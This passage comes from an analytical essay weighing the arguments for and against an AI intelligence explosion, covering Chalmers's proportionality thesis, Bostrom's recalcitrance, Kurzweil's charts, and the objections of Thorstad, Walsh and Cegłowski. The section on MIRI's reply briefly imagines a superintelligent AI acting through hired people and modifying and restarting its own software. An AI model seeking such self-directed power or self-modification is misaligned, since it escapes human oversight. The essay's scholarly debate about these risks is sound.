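In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his original paper and demoted the evolutionary argument to a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out a selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, any beings able to ask how hard it was to evolve would live on such a planet and find that evolution had succeeded. Our own existence would then be about equally likely whether evolving intelligence is easy or extremely hard (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it wouldn't favour either hypothesis. Philosophers disagree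 about this, and Chalmers has some sympathy with a rule of reasoning that would make our existence count in favour of "easy". Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours and we would be here even if it had not.

If part of the evolutionary argument fails, the equivalence premise is little affected, since Chalmers notes that one sound argument for it is enough. But the route to AI matters for the next premise, that AI will lead to AI+, because Chalmers relies there on *extendible methods*, which are ways of making AI that people can easily improve to produce something more intelligent. Most software is extendible in this way. Human reproduction, the current standard method of creating human-level intelligence, is not, because, as Chalmers remarks, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies.

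Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either. Copying a brain more accurately produces a more accurate copy of the same person. Chalmers's main argument for equivalence therefore supports extension the least. Chalmers answers that emulated brains could run faster or in large groups, and so help find an extendible method. This is plausible, but it adds another step to the argument.

The most capable AI systems have come from machine learning, which Chalmers expected to be extendible, so advocates no longer need emulation to support either premise. Most of the remaining doubt concerns amplification.

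### The proportionality thesis

In the argument for amplification, each machine in a chain designs the next. Let δ be the amount by which the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator. If every machine can design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, enough steps will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers points out that δ should be a ratio, such as 10 per cent, because adding a fixed amount each time might not be enough.

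The argument then depends on whether each machine can do this. Chalmers thinks it can because of the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor, it can design machines 10 per cent more intelligent than any its predecessor could design. Chalmers calls this the "most crucial assumption in the argument".

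The thesis could fail if returns diminish. In one of the paper's examples, a 10 per cent gain leads to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table shows what would happen if gains started at 10 per cent and shrank at various rates.

| Each gain compared with the last | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 times the start | 117 times | None |
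| 1% smaller | 2.5 times | 45 times | About 17,000 times |
| 5% smaller | 2.2 times | 6 times | 7 times |
| Half as large | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |

If superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence, steady gains reach it in 49 generations. Gains that shrink by 1 per cent each generation take 65, and gains that shrink by 5 per cent never reach it. Critics and advocates of the amplification premise therefore both need to estimate how fast returns diminish. It isn't enough for a critic to show that they diminish, or for an advocate to show that they do so slowly. The differences would be hard to see early on, since the first three rows still look much alike after ten generations.

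Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of machine that we can build, over perhaps a hundred generations. He gives two reasons to believe it. One is that a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably lead to many intellectual breakthroughs, so the next gain might be larger than 10 per cent. The other is that the computing pioneer Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

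Thorstad replies that the remark about breakthroughs merely restates the thesis, which leaves Chalmers's example of Turing as the only evidence for it. One objection is that this example comes from a single moment, at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics accept that small differences in talent can have large effects at some point in a field's history, but they deny that this will continue through a long process of self-improvement.

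This objection looks right. In Turing's day a gifted designer would have achieved a great deal whether or not returns were going to diminish later, so the example is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The same is true of the thirty years of successful projections from von Foerster's population curve.

Thorstad also objects that the example shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Chalmers cannot repair the example by talking only about design ability, because it is not obvious that Turing's computers could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

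Chalmers had partly prepared for this by restating the argument without intelligence. The restated argument can use any self-amplifying ability, meaning one where a system that has more of it can create systems with even more. Programming might be an example. But the argument then needs another linked premise, that increasing this ability also increases others. Machines that became superb programmers without getting better at science or war would not be far ahead of people overall. The restatement answers people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, but it gives no evidence that any ability amplifies itself for long.

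The 2012 reply added little. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that the argument defines each improvement as at least δ, so the improvements cannot keep shrinking. This is logically correct, but the dispute is about whether machines could keep making improvements of that size. Chalmers called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, and suggested that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on that thesis.

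The reply also describes a parody that a teacher suggested at a talk in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, who is better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can do. AI may differ because designers can change the machine's "brain" as well as what it learns. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot show that an explosion will happen.

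The amplification premise has a partial backup. Even if machines stopped becoming cleverer at AI+, they could still become faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a system might be as far above us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice.

### How hard is the next improvement?

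Bostrom's *Superintelligence* approaches the amplification premise through two quantities. *Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. By definition,

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

This is only a definition, so the forecast of an explosion has to come from assumptions about how the two quantities will change. Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that optimization power rises in proportion to their intelligence, I.

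| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Equation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | dI/dt = k | Linear |
| Stays the same | dI/dt = kI | Exponential |
| Halves | dI/dt = kI² | Hyperbolic |

Bostrom's example of intelligence going to infinity in 18 months needs the last row, in which every improvement makes the next one easier.

The feedback becomes strong only after what Bostrom calls the *crossover*, when the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, illustrates this with Google. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their time searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement would arrive only very slightly sooner. Google benefits from its own product but is nowhere near crossover, whereas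 a company whose products did nearly all its employees' work would be near it.

Bostrom gives five main reasons to expect low recalcitrance once AI reaches human level:

- If the first human-level AI is an emulated brain, programmers may find quick ways to simplify it or to add copies of other brains.
- An AI could greatly increase its knowledge, for example by reading a whole library.
- Its owners could buy more or better hardware.
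- A single clever software insight might be the last missing piece.
- An AI's general reasoning might overtake its specialized methods, and it could then apply that reasoning to improving itself.

Thorstad accepts that the improvements to emulations, knowledge and hardware are plausible but says Bostrom infers too much from them. New technologies usually improve quickly at first, and nothing in these examples shows that the improvement would last long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom himself expects emulations to reach diminishing returns. Thorstad thinks the software insight and the shift to general reasoning restate the hope behind the singularity thesis. They describe ways an explosion could happen, without evidence that any of them is likely.

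Participants in the reading group also questioned the gains expected from knowledge and hardware. They asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. Developers would probably have used any easy source of improvement on the way to human level, leaving none of it for afterwards. This was a good guess, since companies now train language models with vast amounts of text and hardware from the beginning.

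The five reasons describe alternative routes to low recalcitrance at *some* point after AI reaches human level, so together they make that outcome more likely than any one does. They are not fully independent, however. The one about emulation applies only if the first human-level AI is an emulation, while the one about a software insight applies if AI develops differently, so a reader who counts all five is partly adding up reasons that would not all apply in the same future.

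Sustained acceleration requires much more than these five improvements. If each doubled an AI's intelligence, the AI would become 32 times as intelligent. That would matter enormously, but each improvement could happen only once. Hyperbolic growth requires recalcitrance to keep falling well beyond the fifth improvement. *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs the chapter's argument in ten steps, one of which is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, but it cites no page of the chapter for that step.

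Bostrom's best evidence that recalcitrance falls comes from *Moore's law*, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposes that an AI system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly as hardware and software together have done, while the effort behind it stays constant. The system's growth rate is then proportional to its capacity, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity.

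Thorstad objects that this misreads history in two ways. First, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, rather than staying constant. Second, intelligence does not grow in step with hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The rise in effort weakens the argument less than it seems to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so engineers in 2014 were adding transistors about three million times as fast as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 150,000. If intelligence is measured in transistors, recalcitrance fell almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed, and steeply enough for growth to be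 faster than exponential once machines do the research.

Thorstad's objection to the measure is much stronger. If each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, engineers in 2014 were putting in eighteen times the effort for the same gain, so recalcitrance rose eighteenfold. Whether the record supports an explosion or counts against one therefore depends on the scale. Chalmers had already warned that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Moore's law cannot support the amplification premise until the premise's advocates justify their choice of scale.

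Bostrom also expects optimization power to rise because human-level AI will attract money and talent. *Superintelligence 6* examines a comparable case, renewable energy, where public funding jumped in the early 1980s. Several measures of technical progress responded surprisingly little, and some follow nearly straight lines. One example proves little, but it shows that recalcitrance can offset a large increase in effort.

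### A case built from curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* fits the kitchen-sink description better than anything by Chalmers or Bostrom. It has many charts of accelerating technologies, including computer memory, processor performance, disk storage and the internet, and it puts the singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2006) called it a most exhaustive compilation of the arguments and admitted giving up around page 150.

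One set of charts shows major milestones, from the big bang to the internet, arriving at shorter and shorter intervals. Kurzweil presented fifteen lists of milestones as independent evidence. According to Modis, fourteen of them came from Modis's own articles, which had warned that two were not independent, because one consisted of Modis's guesses and the other used dates Modis had supplied. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was the average of thirteen of the others. Including it is double counting, because once you have the thirteen lists, their average has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

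Many of the computing charts overlap in a less obvious way. Memory, processors and supercomputers all improved because manufacturers learned to make smaller transistors, so a chart of each is much closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Another objection is that Kurzweil cherry-picks his data. Hutter, who agrees with almost everything in Chalmers's paper, calls Kurzweil a master of producing such plots but warns readers to be wary of how he selected the data, a point Hutter credits to the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The car dealer who names six good parts out of twenty has the same problem. A rule for choosing the charts would answer the objection, and Kurzweil has one, since his claim is only about *information* technologies. But the rule has to include failures too, such as the clock speed of computer chips, which Kurzweil expected to keep climbing but which levelled off at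 about the time his book appeared.

The writer Kevin Kelly, a critic of Kurzweil, had discussed an attempt to extend the milestone chart into the future. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) replied that this extension was invalid because the charts are meant only to show that acceleration has occurred. He added that one may extend an exponential trend only after checking that the technologies needed to continue it are available and will not reach their limits. If so, the forecast rests on the book's separate discussions of future hardware and software, not on the number of charts.

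In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argues that the limits are near. Natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. Kurzweil accepts this but expects new S-curves to keep replacing old ones, so that growth flattens only after the singularity. Modis answers that such a series is itself part of a larger S-curve.

Neither side's curves have produced good forecasts. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a blog essay, reports that by 2023 a thousand dollars bought about a hundredth of the computing power Kurzweil had projected, even on his own data. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is a delay of ten years. Modis expected transistors per chip to rise less than eightfold from their level in about 2012. By Thorstad's figures, the best chips had 114 billion transistors in 2022, about thirty times the 2012 level implied by doubling every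 two years from 1972.

Even perfect hardware forecasts would support only one of several linked premises. Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and considers software more critical, according to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In 2006 he expected scientists to work out how the several hundred regions of the brain operate within about twenty years, and he expected that knowledge to supply the software.

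Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, attacked this premise. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level software requires understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that science would have to accelerate massively for us to understand the brain well enough by 2045. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book.

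Kurzweil's twenty years have passed, and AI has advanced enormously without a region-by-region account of the brain. The problems Allen saw in brain science did not stop this progress, because developers took another route, building and training new kinds of systems. Kurzweil's forecast of very capable machines has therefore held up better than one of his main reasons for it.

The charts may also support the wrong conclusion. Kurzweil denies that the singularity involves infinite growth and describes a smooth exponential whose effects become transformative once the numbers are large. The early internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, and few people noticed. When it later doubled from 10 million to 20 million, the curve looked the same but the effect on society was far greater. This is a good reason to expect upheaval, but not to expect each generation of AI to improve on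 the last at an accelerating rate.

### One premise carries most of the weight

The invented probabilities from earlier in this section gave a 34 per cent chance of superintelligence. The table shows how far that figure would rise if advocates could establish any one requirement with certainty, and therefore where further evidence would matter most.

| Requirement | Assumed chance | Main support | Total if certain |
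|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 95% | Several convergent arguments, and recent progress | 36% |
| Extension | 90% | AI methods that people can improve | 38% |
| No defeaters | 80% | Competition between countries and companies | 43% |
| Amplification | 50% | Proportionality, low recalcitrance, past trends | 68% |

The result depends on the numbers chosen. Someone as sceptical as Thorstad might put amplification at 5 per cent, which would reduce the total from 34 per cent to about 3 per cent. But any reader who finds amplification by far the most doubtful requirement will get the same pattern, and neither Chalmers nor Thorstad treats the arrival of human-level AI as the main obstacle.

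So the advocates' case is, overall, a series of connected steps rather than a loose collection of reasons, and Chalmers shows exactly how the steps connect. The long lists of reasons appear within the steps, and the longest lists support the steps where more evidence would add least to the overall probability. Another book of arguments for human-level AI and charts of cheaper computing would raise that probability by no more than a few percentage points.

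The support for amplification is weaker than its three entries in the table suggest. Proportionality rests on an intuition and the example of Turing. Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance comes mostly from Moore's law, as do many of Kurzweil's charts, so the two are not independent reasons. Both also rely on a record of human researchers improving computers. Whether machines can keep improving machines depends on how quickly the problems get harder as the researchers get better, and none of the three authors measured that.

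## The case against a singularity, reason by reason

Sceptics have tried to show that machine intelligence would stop accelerating long before it left people far behind. They need more than flaws in the advocates' arguments, because weak support for a claim is not evidence against it. Thorstad, Walsh and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski have each listed reasons for doubt. The lists differ most in what their reasons attack, which largely determines whether those reasons strengthen one another.

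### Why growth might slow

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sensible concept and that AI may come close to the human level. The dispute is about what happens to growth after that. Thorstad's first of five reasons is that the claim of sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. The other four describe things that slow growth down and rest on the evidence available between 2022 and 2024.

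One reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish in the shallows bite readily and are caught first, leaving the wary ones deep down. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. In agriculture, rich countries raised their research spending by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991 while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold, so the productivity of semiconductor research fell by the same factor.

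AI researchers might do better than human ones. Thorstad accepts that they would cope more easily with one cause of the decline, the growing amount a researcher has to know. But the easier ideas get used up no matter who does the research. A better reply for an advocate is that several models of explosive growth, as Thorstad notes, already assume that ideas get harder to find. On those models, research productivity would fall even in a world heading for a singularity. The fall counts heavily against a singularity only if it is too steep for large numbers of AI researchers to make up for, and examples from drugs and farming cannot show whether it is.

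Another reason is that bottlenecks, steps that nobody can speed up along with the rest, can hold back progress. To make better AI hardware, people must mine materials, build factories and generate power, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software may also have bottlenecks if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible.

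Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) condensed the paper for an online forum, where readers questioned this reason. One pointed out that the inputs to AI can often replace each other. Developers who run short of data can write algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. Another asked why bottlenecks had not prevented superhuman chess programs. The chess example proves little, since beating the world champion did not take decades of *accelerating* progress. The point about substitutes is more serious, because a step is only a bottleneck if there is no way around it. Thorstad names some plausible candidates but doesn't show that developers could not work around them.

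Thorstad's main evidence for physical constraints is the slowing of Moore's law. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it hotter, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and the best transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad expects any method of improving AI to meet similar limits eventually. But all growth in a finite universe ends eventually, so a limit counts against the singularity thesis only if growth would probably reach it before machines became far more intelligent than humans.

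The last reason is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. Thorstad cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially over time, but performance improved only linearly. If intelligence in general behaves like this, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

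The choice of scale matters here, as it did for transistors. Under the Elo ratings used in chess and Go, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score about a hundred. So a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites advocates to name a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential increase, and says that nobody has offered a plausible one. The odds of winning are at least a candidate, but an advocate would need to explain why they measure intelligence better than the ratings do.

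### One prior and four overlapping reasons

All five reasons concern growth. They are compatible with human-level AI arriving and being able to design a somewhat better successor. Thorstad's list is stronger for concentrating on the requirement that most needs evidence, but its five reasons carry less weight than five separate pieces of evidence would.

Thorstad treats the demand for extraordinary evidence as a low prior. It sets the odds a reader starts from before weighing the other reasons, and is not itself evidence. A reader who starts at 1 to 99 because the claim is extraordinary has already counted this reason and should not lower the odds for it again.

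A less obvious form of double counting is to set a low prior for the same reasons that are later used to lower it. The natural reason to give sustained, accelerating growth a low prior is that most things that grow fast for a while level off, from bacteria in a dish to the speed of passenger aircraft. Usually this is because resources run out, the easy gains go first, or one slow step holds up the rest, and these are Thorstad's other reasons. If you start at 1 to 9 on these grounds, a probability of 10 per cent, and then halve the odds for each of the remaining four reasons, you end at 1 to 144, or 0.7 per cent. But if the starting odds already took account of those four reasons, the answer should still be 10 per cent. Once the prior reflects how growth generally behaves, only facts about AI in particular should change the odds.

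The four reasons overlap, and Moore's law appears in three of them. Chip research became less productive partly because transistors were approaching the limits of heat and size, so the rising difficulty of finding ideas and the physical constraints are partly the same fact. Thorstad considers the objection that performance at chess or weather prediction improved slowly only because each improvement was harder than the last. He answers that this would "merely relocate the problem, not solve it", which is fair because growth would be slow either way. But if the objection is right, the linear gains in performance result from ideas getting harder to find, so treating the two as separate reasons would count the same slowdown twice.

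### Who has to prove what

Thorstad doesn't claim that any of the five reasons is decisive. In the discussion under Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, objected that growth can be hyperbolic even with strong diminishing returns, and cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns weren't decisive, because an advocate could offset them with stronger assumptions about growth. He called them "one of five reasons to be skeptical" and said that an advocate needed a strong argument to overcome them, and that the leading arguments weren't strong enough.

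This places a burden of proof on advocates. We do something similar when we ask for better evidence from a neighbour who reports a tiger in the garden than from one who reports a fox. Whether the burden is fair depends on the prior, and people agree much less about the prior for a singularity than about how rare tigers are in gardens. Two readers who weigh every argument alike can therefore still differ about whether advocates have met the burden.

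Readers of Harris's summary also disputed the prior. Sevilla said that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called this "deeply misleading", because the fastest sustained growth ever seen was exponential, and thought Sevilla might mean that economies had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, answered that such a move sounded very much like acceleration. Greenblatt's point makes some further acceleration less surprising, but it gives much less support to the claim that machines will soon be as far above us as we are above mice. A low prior for that claim still seems reasonable, though nobody in the exchange worked out how low.

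Advocates should also be able to meet the burden of proof placed on them. One commenter asked what evidence would convince Thorstad, short of an intelligence explosion already in progress. Thorstad gives a partial answer in the paper by requiring a measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and reasons to think that such growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. The paper does not specify how much of this would be enough.

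In October 2025, Thorstad discussed the paper's reception with the podcaster Jacob Haimes in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He acknowledged that some advocates had built rival models of growth, but said he more often received other replies, and he asked opponents for rigorous papers instead of forum posts. An academic with limited time may reasonably want this, but an argument's likelihood ratio, and so its strength as evidence, is the same wherever its author publishes it.

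In the same interview, Thorstad complained that some people defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI will improve but not at an accelerating rate, and then say that nobody ever meant anything stronger. He is entitled to hold Good, Chalmers and Bostrom to what they wrote, but a weaker claim has a higher prior probability. On the forum, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested using "singularity" for a more than tenfold rise in the size of the economy within a decade. Thorstad's reasons bear on that claim too, but its advocates need much less evidence.

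If advocates fail to meet the burden, the probability of their claim stays low because it started low. The abstract of Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported", which fits the argument better. But the published version also says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". That would be true only if advocates shared Thorstad's prior.

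### Walsh's six arguments

Walsh expects superhuman AI but does not treat it as certain. In 2016 he predicted that it would arrive in thirty or forty years, and argued only that its intelligence would probably not undergo runaway exponential growth. Roman Yampolskiy replied to Walsh's six arguments one at a time in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

| Name | Walsh's argument | Yampolskiy's answer |
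|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Speed alone does not bring intelligence | Nobody has tried it, and a dog with thousands of years to learn might play decent chess |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is not a special tipping point | It is special, because a person with unlimited resources could compute anything a computer can |
| Meta-intelligence | Doing a task well is different from being able to improve at it | A superintelligence would be better than people at AI research too |
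| Diminishing returns | Each improvement may be smaller than the last | Shrinking improvements can still add up without limit |
| Limits of intelligence | The universe sets limits on any thinking machine | The limits may be too far away to matter |
| Computational complexity | Some problems defeat even exponentially faster computers | A superintelligence does not have to solve those problems |

The arguments about the dog and about human intelligence are objections to advocates' reasons, not reasons to expect slow growth. If the dog example refutes an advocate's claim that machines will become more intelligent because they think faster, the odds of a singularity only return to where they were before the advocate made that claim. Walsh himself allows that *some* level of intelligence may be a tipping point.

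Yampolskiy answers one of these two arguments better than the other. He observes that an old Intel 286 processor is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster, so more speed can sometimes produce a new ability. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an AI might think with better mental representations, and so improve in quality as well as speed. His answer about human intelligence relies on the Church-Turing thesis, a principle about what a person or a machine could compute with unlimited time and paper. Any laptop already has this power, apart from its finite memory, so the thesis can't explain why self-improvement would take off at the human level.

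Walsh calls the meta-intelligence argument one of the strongest, and Yampolskiy thinks it is probably the strongest. Walsh's evidence was that deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech and images but no better at improving deep learning, which people still had to do. Humans also find it much easier to learn a task than to become better learners, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century. Yampolskiy replies by assuming a machine that already surpasses us at everything, which skips the question of how AI gets that far. Since 2016, AI systems have begun to do part of the research on their own successors, which weakens Walsh's evidence considerably. Even if they did all of it, though, each improvement could still be harder than the last.

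Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a system whose improvements halve each time, so its intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy responds with the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit even though its terms keep shrinking. This correctly shows that diminishing returns need not produce a ceiling, but the series grows very slowly. A machine that improved in this way would need more than 12,000 generations to become ten times as intelligent as it was at the start, and a 44-digit number of generations to become a hundred times as intelligent.

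The last two arguments are one, since Walsh says that computational complexity may be one of the fundamental limits. He also says there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to such a limit, and little reason to think the limit is far above us. If he is right, the existence of limits barely changes the odds of a singularity. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that the complexity argument overlooks extra resources and the large rewards that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

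Walsh therefore gives one important reason that Thorstad does not, the argument about meta-intelligence. Walsh has since written a book that covers the arguments in more detail and, according to an extract published by Scroll.in, adds some new ones. These would strengthen the case only if they are as distinct from the other reasons as the meta-intelligence argument is.

Yampolskiy published a very similar set of objections a year before Walsh, and he calls the match a successful "replication" that gives their shared conclusions more weight. The match deserves less weight than he gives it. Two laboratories that get the same result have each observed the world separately, whereas Yampolskiy and Walsh had both read Chalmers and thought of the same objections. Their agreement shows that the objections occur readily to people, which would be likely whether or not the objections were sound.

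### Cats, emus and believers

Cegłowski gave his talk at a web conference in Zagreb in October 2016. The text, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), shares its title with Bostrom's book and argues against Bostrom's larger claim that an intelligence explosion would endanger humanity. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) featured it as recently as June 2026.

Cegłowski starts with six premises: minds exist, brains run on ordinary physics, many other kinds of mind are possible, computers have plenty of room to improve, an AI would work at electronic speed, and it would want to improve itself. These would have been an excellent framework for the eleven arguments about AI that follow, but he mostly leaves the audience to work out which premise each argument attacks.

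Some of the arguments challenge the claim that an AI would rapidly improve itself. Cegłowski once had a brilliant roommate who did nothing but smoke and play *World of Warcraft*, and he suggests that an intelligent machine might be just as unmotivated to improve itself. A surgeon can't become a genius by repeatedly operating on the part of their own brain that is good at surgery, because the brain's abilities are entangled, and an AI's may be too. Children need years of contact with the world before they can think well, and an AI might need them too.

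Other arguments concern what a superintelligence could do to us. One is that intelligence doesn't guarantee control. The examples given are that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. If this argument is right, superintelligence is less frightening, but no less likely. Cegłowski doubts that people who can't build a secure webcam could give a self-improving AI reliable ethics. That doubt strengthens the case for fearing such an AI, and doesn't show that one will never exist.

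Cegłowski then turns from AI to the people who worry about it. He says that if visitors in strange robes gave you an irrefutable argument that a UFO was coming, you would still be right to suspect a cult. He offers ten more arguments of this kind, including that believers in superintelligence are grandiose, hunger for power, expect to live forever and think they are Batman.

Most groups that have expected the world to be transformed within their lifetimes were wrong, which is a reason to start with low odds. But it is only one reason, and several of the ten arguments restate it. Others are about how unbearable the belief makes people, which is not evidence about AI because a true belief could have the same effect.

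The table sorts the three lists by target. It leaves out Cegłowski's closing comparison of today's science of the mind with alchemy.

| What the arguments attack | Thorstad | Walsh | Cegłowski |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of intelligence | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whether AI would improve itself at all | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| How fast and how far it would improve | 5, including a prior | 4 | 2 |
| Whether superintelligence would be powerful or dangerous | 0 | 0 | 5 |
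| The people who believe in it | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Cegłowski's list comes closest to the kitchen-sink fault. Only six of its twenty-one arguments bear directly on the singularity, and the rest support other conclusions, but a listener could leave feeling that all twenty-one had refuted it. The talk was comic, though, and Cegłowski says that he wants to "vaccinate" his audience against an idea, not to settle the question. Walsh keeps to one conclusion but mixes objections to other people's reasons with reasons of his own. Thorstad's list is the closest of the three to a cumulative case, and its main fault is that its items overlap.

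### Answering reasons one at a time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had also published Yudkowsky's piece on the three schools, answered the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The *Response* replies to each argument in turn, counting twenty-two because it includes the alchemists. It argues that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier. The AI could also install an improvement to its own software and restart, which no brain surgeon can do to their own brain. Learning medicine from a year of records from Britain's National Health Service would give it the equivalent of fifty thousand years of a doctor's experience.

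MIRI also proposes a test for arguments about things that nobody can yet observe. A useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false, which is the idea behind a likelihood ratio. Dismissing a clown's claim because he is a clown fails this test, since the reply works equally well whether he says that 2 + 2 = 5 or that 2 + 2 = 4. MIRI distrusts Cegłowski's arguments about believers for this reason. Some of them are weak evidence, since movements that look like cults are wrong more often than movements that don't, but that resemblance matters much less once you can examine the believers' arguments directly.

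The item-by-item format of MIRI's reply makes one important concession easy to miss. Cegłowski had argued that the AI of 2016 succeeded by feeding large amounts of data into fairly simple networks, which offered no obvious way for a system to keep improving itself. MIRI replies that this may be true (adding in brackets that it may not be), but that AI safety would deserve attention anyway. This is a reasonable defence of safety research, but it leaves unanswered one of Cegłowski's most relevant objections to the singularity thesis, and the list gives that objection no more prominence than the argument about emus.

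MIRI does better at the end, where a short list is enough to show a sceptic which claims to dispute. It names five propositions and says that it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it stopped believing any of them. One is that computing power can be used for self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.

Arguments must first be judged one at a time, but it is a mistake to stop there. *MIRI's A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) says that we should "sum all the valid support, and only the valid support", which requires finding out which arguments are valid before adding them up. Suppose four independent objections to a singularity each have a likelihood ratio of 0.7. Any one of them would lower a probability of 50 per cent only to 41, so a defender can truthfully say of each that it leaves the question open. All four together would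 lower it to 19 per cent. Yampolskiy's replies to Walsh have this weakness, because they mostly show that each of six objections *may* fail, and it doesn't follow that all six do.

An online critic of Thorstad's working paper listed six alleged errors in it, though the critic also rejects the singularity hypothesis, on other grounds. Some of the points are good. Drug research may have slowed because of faults in the healthcare system, crop yields are a poor measure of how many ideas agricultural researchers have, and Thorstad doesn't identify a specific bottleneck that would stop an intelligence explosion.

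But the list doesn't show how much these errors matter. One is that Thorstad wrongly assumes AI would be good at handling large amounts of knowledge, but he had offered this as a concession to advocates, so correcting it would strengthen his case. Another is two unnecessary words in a sentence about bottlenecks, and a reader replied that the point stands without them. The critic did not discuss the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, which is the evidence closest to AI, and had only skimmed the paper after the part on bottlenecks. Someone who judged the paper by the number of errors would think its case had failed, though the criticism left most of it untouched.

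In a more damaging objection on the forum, Sevilla accepted that ideas get harder to find but pointed to models in which growth accelerates anyway, because AI adds researchers faster than the problems get harder. To answer this, Thorstad would have to show that the slowdown is steep enough to outweigh the extra researchers, which more examples of slowing research would not establish.

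## Putting the reasons into one model of growth

We can use a small mathematical model to work out exactly how fast AI researchers would have to multiply to outpace the growing difficulty of research. We can also match each of the sceptics' reasons to a part of the model, which makes it easier to see when two of them make the same point.

### Researchers against difficulty

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much AI work. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on improving A, and that the stock of computers stays fixed. The model has two lines:

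growth rate of A = k × research input ÷ Aᵇ

research input = c × A

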